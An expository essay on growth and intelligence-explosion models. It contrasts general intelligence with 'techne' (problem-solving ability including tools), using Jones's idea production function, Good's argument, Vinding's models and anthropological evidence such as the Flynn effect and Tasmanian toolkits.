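# Technological Capability or General Intelligence: What Drives Progress in Growth and Intelligence Explosion Models

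## What do models of growth and intelligence explosions take to drive technological progress?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, and technology advances far faster than people alone could advance it. Economists study a similar but slower feedback loop, in which a society's existing knowledge helps it discover more. Modeling either process requires choosing a driver, the variable whose growth produces further technological progress. Writers on AI usually choose general intelligence, which is a single agent's cognitive ability across many kinds of task, not counting the tools it has.

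People today have much the same brains as people had 20,000 years ago but vastly more technology, so something other than the brain must explain most of the growth. It could be the number of people working on problems, the knowledge they share or the tools they use. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg have proposed "techne", a general ability to solve problems, including by using technological artifacts. A model of progress has to specify which of these quantities to track, and the right choice may change once machines do the research.

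### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Its standard version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reprints the key passage. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
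2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left the fourth step implicit. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

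The second step counts designing machines as one of the "intellectual activities", which few people would dispute. But the definition in the first step compares the machine with one person at a time, whereas teams design modern computers, using software, measuring instruments, a large body of earlier designs, and factories that can turn a drawing into a working part. The third step treats skill at an intellectual activity as the ability to produce a better machine, and omits everything else that production requires. A clever enough machine might supply the rest too, but that is a further claim that the argument needs.

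Good's earlier versions are also vague about what is supposed to grow. In his lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the explosion begins when a machine can design a better one, and as a result people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it for a "far more economical and larger machine", though economy and size are not the same as intelligence. He expected "explosive development" in science to follow, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He also remarked that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

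The four steps also leave open how much better each machine will be. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the multiplication factor k of a nuclear pile, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first man-made pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If an AI gets only logarithmic returns on its effort, because search problems grow exponentially harder, its self-improvement fizzles out like a pile with k below 1. Good's premises are compatible with both this outcome and self-sustaining improvement.

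### The idea production function

Economists have an equation for the corresponding quantity in a whole economy. The idea production function says how fast the technology level rises, given research effort and the level already reached:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

This form goes back to Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Its symbols mean the following:

- A is the technology level, here the stock of ideas. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, treats ideas as instructions or recipes, such as a chip design, a method of encryption or a retailer's business model.
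- dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research effort adds up when many people work in parallel.
- β, which is above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as the stock grows.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, such as two teams making the same discovery in the same year, and for the time large projects lose to coordination. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new ideas by only about 41 percent, and doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers.

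The exponent 1−β combines two opposing effects. Old ideas help people find new ones, as calculus helped physics. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first, and Jones compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, but not strong enough to keep the growth rate from falling. With β at 0.5, for example, quadrupling the stock of ideas doubles the flow of new ones, so the percentage growth rate halves. When β exceeds 1, even the absolute flow falls as the stock rises.

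A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain exponential growth. For A to grow at a constant rate g, L^λ has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which gives g = λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ = 1, β = 2 and a workforce growing by 2 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year. Earlier models in effect set β to zero, which implies that a larger research workforce makes growth permanently faster. Jones (1995) rejected that prediction because it did not fit the record of industrialized economies.

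The equation offers an answer to the puzzle about brains because it doesn't require cleverer researchers. Native ability is part of δ, and technology can keep growing with δ fixed as long as L grows. Ideas are also nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it intact for everyone else, so ten factories can use one chip design. In Jones's simplest model, output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per head, and a person with an unchanged brain gets richer as others make discoveries. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) attributes long-run growth to the degree of increasing returns, which follow from this nonrivalry, multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. The paper includes human talent through rising educational attainment, and the 2021 working-paper version adds the talented people whom poverty and discrimination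 have kept out of research, as well as the possibility that AI could augment or replace human researchers.

But Yudkowsky draws the opposite inference from the same history. Agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, although nobody could reinvest them in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could reinvest in all of these, so he argues that its growth should be much faster than anything in the human record. The history of technology shows that progress can happen without growth in individual intelligence, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen if individual intelligence grew, because δ has hardly changed.

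### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a loop of this kind explodes depends on how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. A simpler equation isolates that feature:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r is the strength of the feedback. When r = 0, the technology level does not affect progress, and growth is linear, with the same amount added each year. When r = 1, each doubling of A doubles the amount added per year, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises with A and A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so all three paths begin by adding 0.1 a year.

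| Growth | r | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 2.00 | 10 | 100 | no finite value |

A small difference in r has little effect at first but a large effect eventually. With r = 1.1, A is 2.87 after ten years, only slightly above the exponential path, but it becomes infinite after 100 years. Ten years of noisy data would not be enough to distinguish the two paths.

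With the number of researchers held constant, the idea production function is this equation with r = 1−β, which is below 1. The standard economic model therefore does not explode by itself, but it can if L rises along with A. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of world population works this way, and Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) gives the derivation. Kremer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and that people before modern times lived at subsistence, so better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Together, these assumptions make population grow in proportion to its square, which is the r = 2 row of the table. Individual ability stays constant in the model. Models of automated AI research get a similar effect by counting AI systems as researchers.

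A hyperbolic growth model can be useful even if the quantity it describes never becomes infinite. World population has departed from the hyperbolic curve since about 1970. Some economists reject such equations because they reach an infinite value. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that a plausible account of knowledge can never let it become infinite in finite time, which left them with only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a model can fit well for a long time and then fail as other factors take over, and that the infinite value marks roughly where to expect the change. Sandberg's view seems better, since economists also use exponential growth models even though exponential growth cannot go on forever in a finite world.

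### Three meanings of "intelligence"

None of these equations has a variable called intelligence, so people who apply them to AI have to decide what the word means. They have used it to mean one agent's cognitive ability, the total amount of research labour, and a whole system's ability to get things done.

The sense of "intelligence" closest to ordinary usage is a single agent's cognitive ability. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Speed alone does not provide this ability. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running very fast and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

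Research labour depends on how many minds are at work and how fast they run. Hutter considers a simulated society that spends all its extra computing power on extra inhabitants. The society may produce more inventions per year, but no inhabitant becomes more intelligent. Several recent models of AI progress use A for the computational efficiency of AI systems that already do research as well as people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that these models do not really describe an intelligence explosion, and that "labour explosion" would be a more exact name.

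The ability of a whole system depends on its tools, its stored knowledge and how its members work together. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test, and he listed large computer networks and their users among the possible superhuman intelligences. Yudkowsky writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Techne is also an ability of a whole system. Larger groups don't necessarily have more of this ability. Hutter grants that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part in them.

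A laboratory can gain research labour or technological capability without its researchers becoming more intelligent. If a laboratory with 100 researchers hires 300 more of the same ability, its research labour rises fourfold and, with λ at 0.5, its output of ideas doubles. If it buys a better microscope instead, it can do things it could not do before with the same labour and individual ability. Only a rise in what each researcher can work out unaided would count as growth in general intelligence. In the idea production function, that rise would appear in δ, while hiring appears in L. The microscope has no obvious place unless the modeller adds equipment as a separate input.

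### What grows in models of the singularity

Authors have long differed over which of these quantities they mean. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, among them infinite progress, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the point where growth starts to slow. Two of the nine directly concern what drives progress. In "self-improving technology", better technology lets people develop still better technology faster, while in an "intelligence explosion", smarter systems improve themselves. The two often appear together, but either could happen without the other.

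The formal models in his survey mostly describe growth in labour, knowledge or output. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model tracks the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. A fixed yearly budget buys machines of roughly human ability, and computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. If the price of computing initially halves every four years, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years on Solomonoff's standard budget, and after 21.51 years on a hundredth of it. This growth comes from adding machines, which need not become more intelligent. Hans Moravec modelled "world knowledge" that speeds up computers. With only human researchers, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed exponentially, as in Moore's law, but once computers produce the knowledge themselves, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Robin Hanson modelled economic output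 when machines can take over skilled work. He found growth at least ten times faster than today's, without assuming that technological progress speeds up as the economy does.

One family of models in the survey does include research tools such as the microscope, by adding capital (equipment and other produced means of research) to the inputs of the idea production function. In these models, tools and accumulated knowledge can together produce an explosion that neither could produce alone. Technology can reach infinity in finite time, even with a fixed population of researchers, if the exponents on capital and existing technology add up to more than 1.

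Only one of the sketches, which Sandberg drew from an informal argument of Yudkowsky's, uses machine intelligence itself as the growing variable. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly and eventually crosses the human level. The crossing may surprise people, but without feedback there is no explosion. Sandberg concluded that the field lacked models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and suspected that building one would require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a way to bound what they can do. Yudkowsky agreed three years later and posed the task as an open problem. In 2026 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still counted the lack of such a model as an important gap, and found it "remarkably unclear" what A should represent. Modellers have made progress by defining A as something they can count, such as ideas,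 output or computations saved. Their equations can support a forecast of an explosion in those quantities, but Good's conclusion about intelligence needs a separate argument.

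## What is techne, and how does it differ from intelligence?

Good compared the intellect of a machine with that of a person but did not consider tools. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) include tools in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They examine the assumptions behind the claim, defended by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, that superintelligent machines pose a major existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. They conclude that human organisations could control AI.

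The paper's argument depends on the distinction between intelligence and techne, a Greek word for craft or skill. Techne presumably includes both what a person can work out unaided and what they can do with equipment. The equipment itself is not techne, since someone who inherits a lathe but cannot operate it gains no ability to solve problems.

### The argument from techne

The argument has eight steps:

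1. Intelligence is the cognitive capacity of an individual.
2. Techne is a more general ability to solve problems, including by using artifacts.
3. Human techne has improved considerably over historical time, while human intelligence has changed little.
4. To outdo people, a machine would therefore need greater techne, not just greater intelligence.
5. Techne varies more between individual people than intelligence does.
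6. A machine with growing techne would therefore overtake the least capable people long before the most capable.
7. The transition would therefore probably be prolonged, not explosive.
8. Human organisations could therefore control AI.

Jebari and Lundborg state most of these steps in their abstract, but steps 4 and 6 are reconstructions that connect the others. The "therefore" in step 8 is also a reconstruction. They derive control from constraints on the explosion scenario but don't list those constraints. A slow transition is the most likely one, because it would give organisations time to react.

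Step 4 is the objection to Good and Bostrom. If step 3 is right, a machine that merely matched a human brain would lack most of what makes modern people capable. It would need its own equipment or access to someone else's.

Some invented numbers show how step 6 is supposed to work. Suppose a machine gains 10 points a year on some scale of ability. If human intelligence spans 20 points on that scale, the machine goes from the bottom of the human range to the top in two years. If human techne spans 200 points, that takes 20 years. The calculation assumes that one scale fits both abilities and that the machine's pace stays constant.

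The argument also has to be consistent about whose techne is growing. Step 5 compares individuals, so techne must belong to individuals, but the historical growth in step 3 is most obvious for whole societies. A modern office worker can cross an ocean in a day but could not build any part of the aircraft. If techne includes everything that a person's society makes available, it has risen enormously, but two people in the same city have nearly the same amount. If it includes only what people can make and repair themselves, the office worker may have less of it than a medieval farmer. The argument works best if techne covers the tools a person can actually use, whether or not they understand them. It is then plausible that average techne has risen and that wealth, training and position produce large differences between individuals.

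### Vinding's two models of growth

The writer Magnus Vinding makes a similar distinction but uses the word "intelligence" for both abilities. "Intelligence 1" means individual cognitive abilities, which people usually associate with IQ, and "Intelligence 2" means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive abilities help people achieve goals, so Intelligence 1 is part of Intelligence 2, and the dispute is over how large a part it is. Putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes a lot of thinking, but it also takes cranes, rockets and fuel.

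Intelligence 1 matches what Jebari and Lundborg call intelligence. Intelligence 2 is close to techne, except that Vinding applies it to a whole civilisation as readily as to a person. He builds two simple models of economic and technological growth on the distinction, as opposite ends of a spectrum:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck to growth | Mainly individual human cognitive abilities | Many things, including cognitive abilities, hardware, manufacturing and energy |
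| What to track | The share of human cognitive abilities that machines surpass | The contribution of external tools to what people achieve |
| How machines surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth | Quite suddenly, perhaps in weeks or months | Gradually, over many decades or even centuries |
| Forecast | A growth explosion, with the economy doubling in months or weeks | Roughly continuous progress along existing trends |

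In Model 1, human minds limit progress until machines surpass enough of their abilities. The machines then become the limiting factor, but they can keep improving themselves, so growth takes off. In Model 2, technology has been improving itself for centuries, because the tools people already have determine which new ones they can make. By 1500, people's tools included scientific instruments and equipment for farming and mining. The whole set of tools improves without any single tool needing to redesign itself.

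Vinding prefers Model 2. He argues, for instance, that if combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have turned negative until people had rebuilt them. This shows that growth depended on these technologies, but not that they were bottlenecks, meaning inputs whose increase would noticeably raise growth. Growth would also have stopped without drinking water, yet more drinking water would not have sped it up much. Imagining more of an input is therefore more useful for finding bottlenecks than imagining its removal. Vinding (2016) tries this in *When Machines Improve Machines*, where he imagines a million times as many agents working on better software and expects hardware production and energy to become the new limits.

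Someone can accept the broader notion of intelligence without accepting Model 2's forecast. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler doubt that one self-improving machine will set off an explosion. They expect many AI systems and industries to develop together, much as in Model 2, but still think explosive growth is quite likely. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) shares Vinding's emphasis on tools without using his models, and attributes human power to the use of tools, not to raw intelligence.

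### Definitions based on goals

Vinding took his broad definition from work on machine intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed experts' definitions and distilled them into one that Hutter was still using in 2012: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) classifies this as a definition based on the relationship between agent and environment. Legg and Hutter deliberately don't list mental faculties. Reasoning, planning and learning matter to them only through their effect on performance, and a machine could perform well using faculties that people lack.

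They also give the definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward stays within a fixed bound

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward defines the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
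- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favor simpler environments. An environment whose shortest description is 10 bits longer than another's gets 1/1024 of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this preference for simplicity. The formula defines intelligence but can't be used as a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment.

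In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. An agent that always guesses one head does as well as possible in the fair game but badly in many others, so its score across all environments is low.

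The formula also gives a way to separate intelligence from techne. Suppose an agent gets a better tool, and the tool counts as part of the environment. The agent chooses actions by the same rule as before, but those actions now achieve more, so V rises in its actual environment. Υ stays the same because it already covers every environment, with and without the tool. Techne is therefore like V in the actual world, averaged over the problems that someone might want to solve there, while Υ is closer to intelligence in the narrow sense. Legg and Hutter's definition need not track techne, even though it sounds like a definition of it.

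Jebari and Lundborg later used "intelligence" in a broader sense. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), they argue that a specialised AI such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, cannot turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many different contexts. They treat intelligence there as an agent's ability "to change the world in accordance with its desires". This is close to techne, because better tools increase that ability. Taken literally, the definition implies that a person is more intelligent with a bulldozer than with a spade.

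The most likely explanation is that they were adopting the vocabulary of the writers they criticise. They introduce the definition with "in this context" and warn that "intelligence" has many misleading connotations. The two quantities are still distinct, but "intelligence" now refers to the other one. This matters for the historical premise because human intelligence may have changed little in the 2018 sense but has risen enormously in the 2020 sense. It also matters for forecasts, since a machine could surpass an unaided person long before it surpassed a person with modern equipment.

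An example in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* supports the narrower meaning of intelligence. A person in an experiment has to collect apples that are out of reach, and fails to realise that a nearby ladder would help. Most observers would call this person unintelligent, but they would not if there were no ladder, even though the person would collect no more apples. They are judging the cognitive ability to notice a solution, and the ladder contributes to techne only when someone sees its use.

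The 2020 definition also differs from techne because it does not require general ability. It measures how well an agent satisfies its own desires, however narrow, so Jebari and Lundborg can call AlphaZero superintelligent at arranging chess pieces into winning positions. By the same standard, an agent that desired only to stay still could be superintelligent without being able to think. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by testing an agent on many goals it did not choose. Techne also avoids it because it is a general ability to solve problems.

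### An engineer, a workshop and a firm

An example with invented numbers illustrates the differences. Suppose an engineer takes on repair and construction work in a town with 20 typical jobs. Without tools, she can finish 4 of them, such as finding out why a pump has failed or working out how thick a beam must be. With a workshop that has a lathe, welding equipment, measuring instruments and a computer, she can finish 12. A firm that employs her and 50 other people and has its own foundry can finish 19.

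| | Engineer alone | Engineer with workshop | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of 20 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| Intelligence, 2018 sense (Vinding's Intelligence 1) | Starting level | Unchanged | Unchanged for each person; the definition does not cover firms |
| Techne (Vinding's Intelligence 2) | Low | Higher | Highest, if a firm can have techne |
| Intelligence, 2020 sense | Low | Higher | Highest, if the firm is an agent |
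| Legg and Hutter's measure | Starting level | Unchanged if the workshop is environment; may change if it is part of the agent | A separate score for the firm as a new agent |

When the engineer moves into the workshop, she gains techne without becoming more intelligent. The gain still depends on her intelligence, because a person who could not read a drawing might finish only 5 jobs there. Intelligence and tools are partly complements in this example, so the 8 extra jobs come from the combination and cannot be uniquely divided between the two.

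Someone who spends years in a workshop may also get better at reasoning without tools. Vinding separates cognitive talents from cognitive abilities for this reason. A talent for mathematics is a capacity to learn it, while mathematical ability also requires a culture that can teach it. The premise that human intelligence has hardly changed is more plausible for talents than for abilities, since many more people can now read and calculate.

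The firm adds colleagues and a way of organising them. A metallurgist can answer in a minute a question that would have taken the engineer a month, and several jobs can go on at once. Nobody has to become more intelligent for this to happen, and no new tool is needed. But the firm complicates the idea that techne belongs to individuals. Two equally intelligent people can differ greatly in techne because of their jobs, since a managing director can direct the foundry and the staff, while a junior employee can use only a small part of the firm.

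Some firms also make the tools they use. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, gives the example of the chipmaker Intel. Teams of people and computers design its processors, and faster processors then run better simulation and design software, which the teams use to design the next generation. In this self-improvement loop, the firm's techne grows while its employees' brains stay the same. Naam observed in 2010 that the loop had not produced runaway growth, and that Intel's growth was slowing. One company is weak evidence about such loops in general, particularly since people still did an essential part of the design work.

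### Where the agent ends

Several entries in the table depend on whether the workshop counts as part of the engineer or part of her surroundings. Legg and Hutter's framework needs a boundary between agent and environment, but it describes only their roles and leaves the boundary to whoever applies it. Legg and Hutter themselves draw it in different places. When they discuss an older definition of intelligence as the abilities needed to advance within a culture, they count culture as part of the environment. But they also discuss John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They reply that the performance of the whole system is what matters, which makes the rulebook part of the agent. If the same book were in a public library, it would presumably count as culture, and therefore as part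 of the environment.

Reward raises a similar difficulty. Pain seems to belong to the person who feels it, but an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum. Legg and Hutter therefore put reward in the environment, while granting that a separate goal system would be more accurate. Jebari and Lundborg treat an agent as something separate from its environment that behaves so as to attain its goals. They attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour this helps to predict, so bacteria count as agents, and a firm plausibly does too. None of this settles whether a ladder is part of the person standing on it. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), a paper about how intelligent agents become distinct individuals, treats definitions like Legg and Hutter's as problematic from the start.

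Vinding doubts that there is a principled line between techne and intelligence. He regards cognitive abilities as tools themselves, and sees "tools all the way down", from RNA and DNA to the structures of the brain. Long multiplication partly supports him, because it is a cultural invention that works as a tool on paper and as a cognitive ability once someone has learned to do it mentally. Vinding was responding to a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, in which one of them held that intelligence is not in the tools, and that tools amplify the advantage of being more intelligent than the competition. This view has some merit, since it takes an engineer's intelligence to find new uses for a lathe. But cognition could have this special role without being the main bottleneck to growth, so the point does not refute Model 2.

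The computer scientist John McCarthy drew the line elsewhere when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". His definition excludes the engineer's lathe but includes the workshop computer, which calculates stresses that she could not work out by hand. It therefore counts some of her tools, as well as her brain, as part of intelligence. A simpler test is to ask which abilities she would keep if she were moved to an empty room. She would still have her training but not the computer. The test works less well for an AI system, which has no body to mark its limits. Its trained parameters, the chips that run it, a calculator program and a search engine may all contribute to one answer, and a developer could package them together or separately.

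For growth models, where the boundary of techne is drawn matters less than drawing it consistently. If a modeller counts the workshop as part of the engineer's techne and again as capital, the model will overstate what the engineer and workshop produce together. Comparisons between people and machines also need the same boundary on both sides, so either both should have their usual tools or an unaided person should be compared with a bare AI model. If techne includes every tool an agent can use, a machine need not build its techne from nothing. An AI system that could place orders and pay for them could hire the engineer's firm, and so could already use part of the human techne it was supposed to overtake.

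## Did human technology grow because people became more intelligent?

The argument from techne depends on the premise that technology has advanced enormously while human intelligence has hardly changed. Nobody disputes the advance in technology, but the claim about intelligence is harder to check because nobody gave intelligence tests before the twentieth century. Researchers have to rely on the size of old skulls for most of the period and on test scores for the last hundred years or so.

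### Brain size and IQ scores

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) report in *Innovation in the collective brain* that the human brain is 3.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's and tripled in size in the last few million years. Nearly all of that growth came before anyone farmed, wrote or smelted metal. Researchers disagree about whether brains have shrunk or stayed the same size over the last 20,000 years. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls in 2021 and estimated that brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the data in 2022 and found no decline over the past 30,000 years. On either view, brain growth does not explain the invention of farming or the steam engine.

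However, brain size is only a rough guide to ability. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found that its correlation with IQ among living people is about 0.24, so differences in brain volume account for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Brains could also have changed in ways that skulls don't preserve.

IQ scores, however, have risen a great deal. Psychologists scale the tests so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Since the first tests, average performance has improved by roughly 3 points per decade, a rise known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, people a century ago would have averaged about 70 on today's scale, close to the level at which psychologists now consider diagnosing intellectual disability. As Muthukrishna and Henrich remark, this would make much of the population in earlier generations "barely functional".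 Those generations ran railways and telephone exchanges, so the tests must partly measure something other than what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Muthukrishna and Henrich think IQ measures how much a person has absorbed of the knowledge and thinking habits useful in modern schools and offices. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, each extra year added an estimated 3.7 IQ points. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people in Bolivia, age accounted for 52 percent of the variation in children's scores in villages with schools, but less than 1 percent in villages without them. The villages may have differed in other ways, but maturation alone cannot explain the contrast, because children's brains mature with or without a school.

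The main evidence against this reading is that scores also rose sharply on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. Its designers meant it to measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without help from education. If it does, reasoning itself may have improved, perhaps through better health and nutrition as well as schooling. Muthukrishna and Henrich reply that even abstract puzzles reward a style of thinking that people learn from their culture. Either way, the cause of the rise was probably not genetic. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose among those born up to the mid-1970s and then fell among those born later, and that the same pattern appeared between brothers.

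The premise is therefore reasonably well supported for native capacity but less so for trained ability. A population that has learned to read, calculate and think in abstractions can probably do more research, and this may have contributed to twentieth-century technology. But the Flynn effect came too late to explain the earlier growth, since a rise of 3 points per decade starting in 1700 would imply that people then had an average IQ of about 4.

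### The collective brain

Anthropologists attribute much of the growth in human technology to cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge and tools and improve them over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain" in which individuals are like neurons and inventions emerge from the connections between them. Many European explorers had large brains and good educations but failed to survive in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked the local know-how.

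On this account, new ideas come from luck, combining existing ideas and small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection after reading the same essays by Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they selected these cases and that nobody has compared the sources of innovation in a random sample. Accidents also make good stories, so people probably remember them better than years of deliberate work. Goodyear already knew the rubber industry's problems and could recognise a solution when he saw it.

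Three things speed up innovation in a collective brain. The first is sociality, the number of people each person can learn from. The second is the accuracy of copying, which teaching and writing improve. The third is variety, since some deviations from established practice turn out to be improvements. Intelligence can affect all three, but a society can also improve them by building schools or roads.

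People can even improve a device without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants could slide four weights along its spokes to make it faster. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two designs and speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reaches a similar conclusion from such experiments, though it attributes large leaps to luck and recombination.

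The wheel had only four movable parts and gave an immediate result. Blind adjustment would work much less well in a chip factory, where each product passes through hundreds of steps and a mistake may show up weeks later. The experiment shows that technology can improve without better understanding, but understanding may still be important for modern research.

### Henrich's model of Tasmania

If technology depends on the collective brain, a society that loses some of its connections should lose technology even if its members are as intelligent as before. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) applied this idea to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these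 and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools then disappeared from the record.

In Henrich's model, a generation of N learners tries to copy a skill, such as making nets, from the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill z changes in each generation by

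Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here, a is the typical loss in copying, and b measures how widely the learners' results vary. (Henrich writes α and β, but β already has another meaning in the idea production function.) The first term lowers skill and the second raises it. A larger group helps because the best of 4,000 attempts is likely to be better than the best of 1,000. The following table uses invented values, with b = 1 for both skills.

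| | Hard skill (a = 8) | Easy skill (a = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +0.87 | +2.87 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | −0.52 | +1.48 |
| Learners needed to avoid losing the skill | about 1,670 | about 230 |

When the group shrinks, people lose the hard skill but keep improving the easy one. This fits Henrich's reading of the record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while more complicated equipment disappeared. He estimates that Tasmania's population of 4,000 included about 800 effective learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it.

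Several archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they no longer needed them in their climate. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher place and used bows, barbed harpoons, nets and sewn canoes. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanian one and was in contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich's model assumes that all human populations have the same cognitive abilities, so it can produce a large difference in technology without any difference in intelligence.

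### Toolkits and group size

Tasmania is a single case, and comparing many societies is a better test. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time of early European contact, as well as the working parts in each tool. In two examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited bamboo crab trap has 16.

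Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds, or 250 times the population with only five to six times the tools. Yap was an exception, with 43 kinds of tool and fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds and 8,000 people. The sample had only ten societies, one of them much larger than the rest, so the result is suggestive at best.

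*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar result in a larger sample of 40 small farming and herding groups. Differences in population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts. The risk of food shortages, the main rival explanation, had no significant effect. By contrast, *Tool use as adaptation* discusses data on North American hunter-gatherers in which groups facing greater environmental risk had richer toolkits, presumably because specialised equipment protects people from going hungry.

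Laboratory experiments avoid some of these complications because the researcher chooses the group size. In 2013, Derex and colleagues showed groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players how to make two tools in a computer game, a simple arrowhead and a more rewarding but more difficult fishing net. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that this is evidence about whether groups keep a complex technology, not whether they make technology more complex over time.

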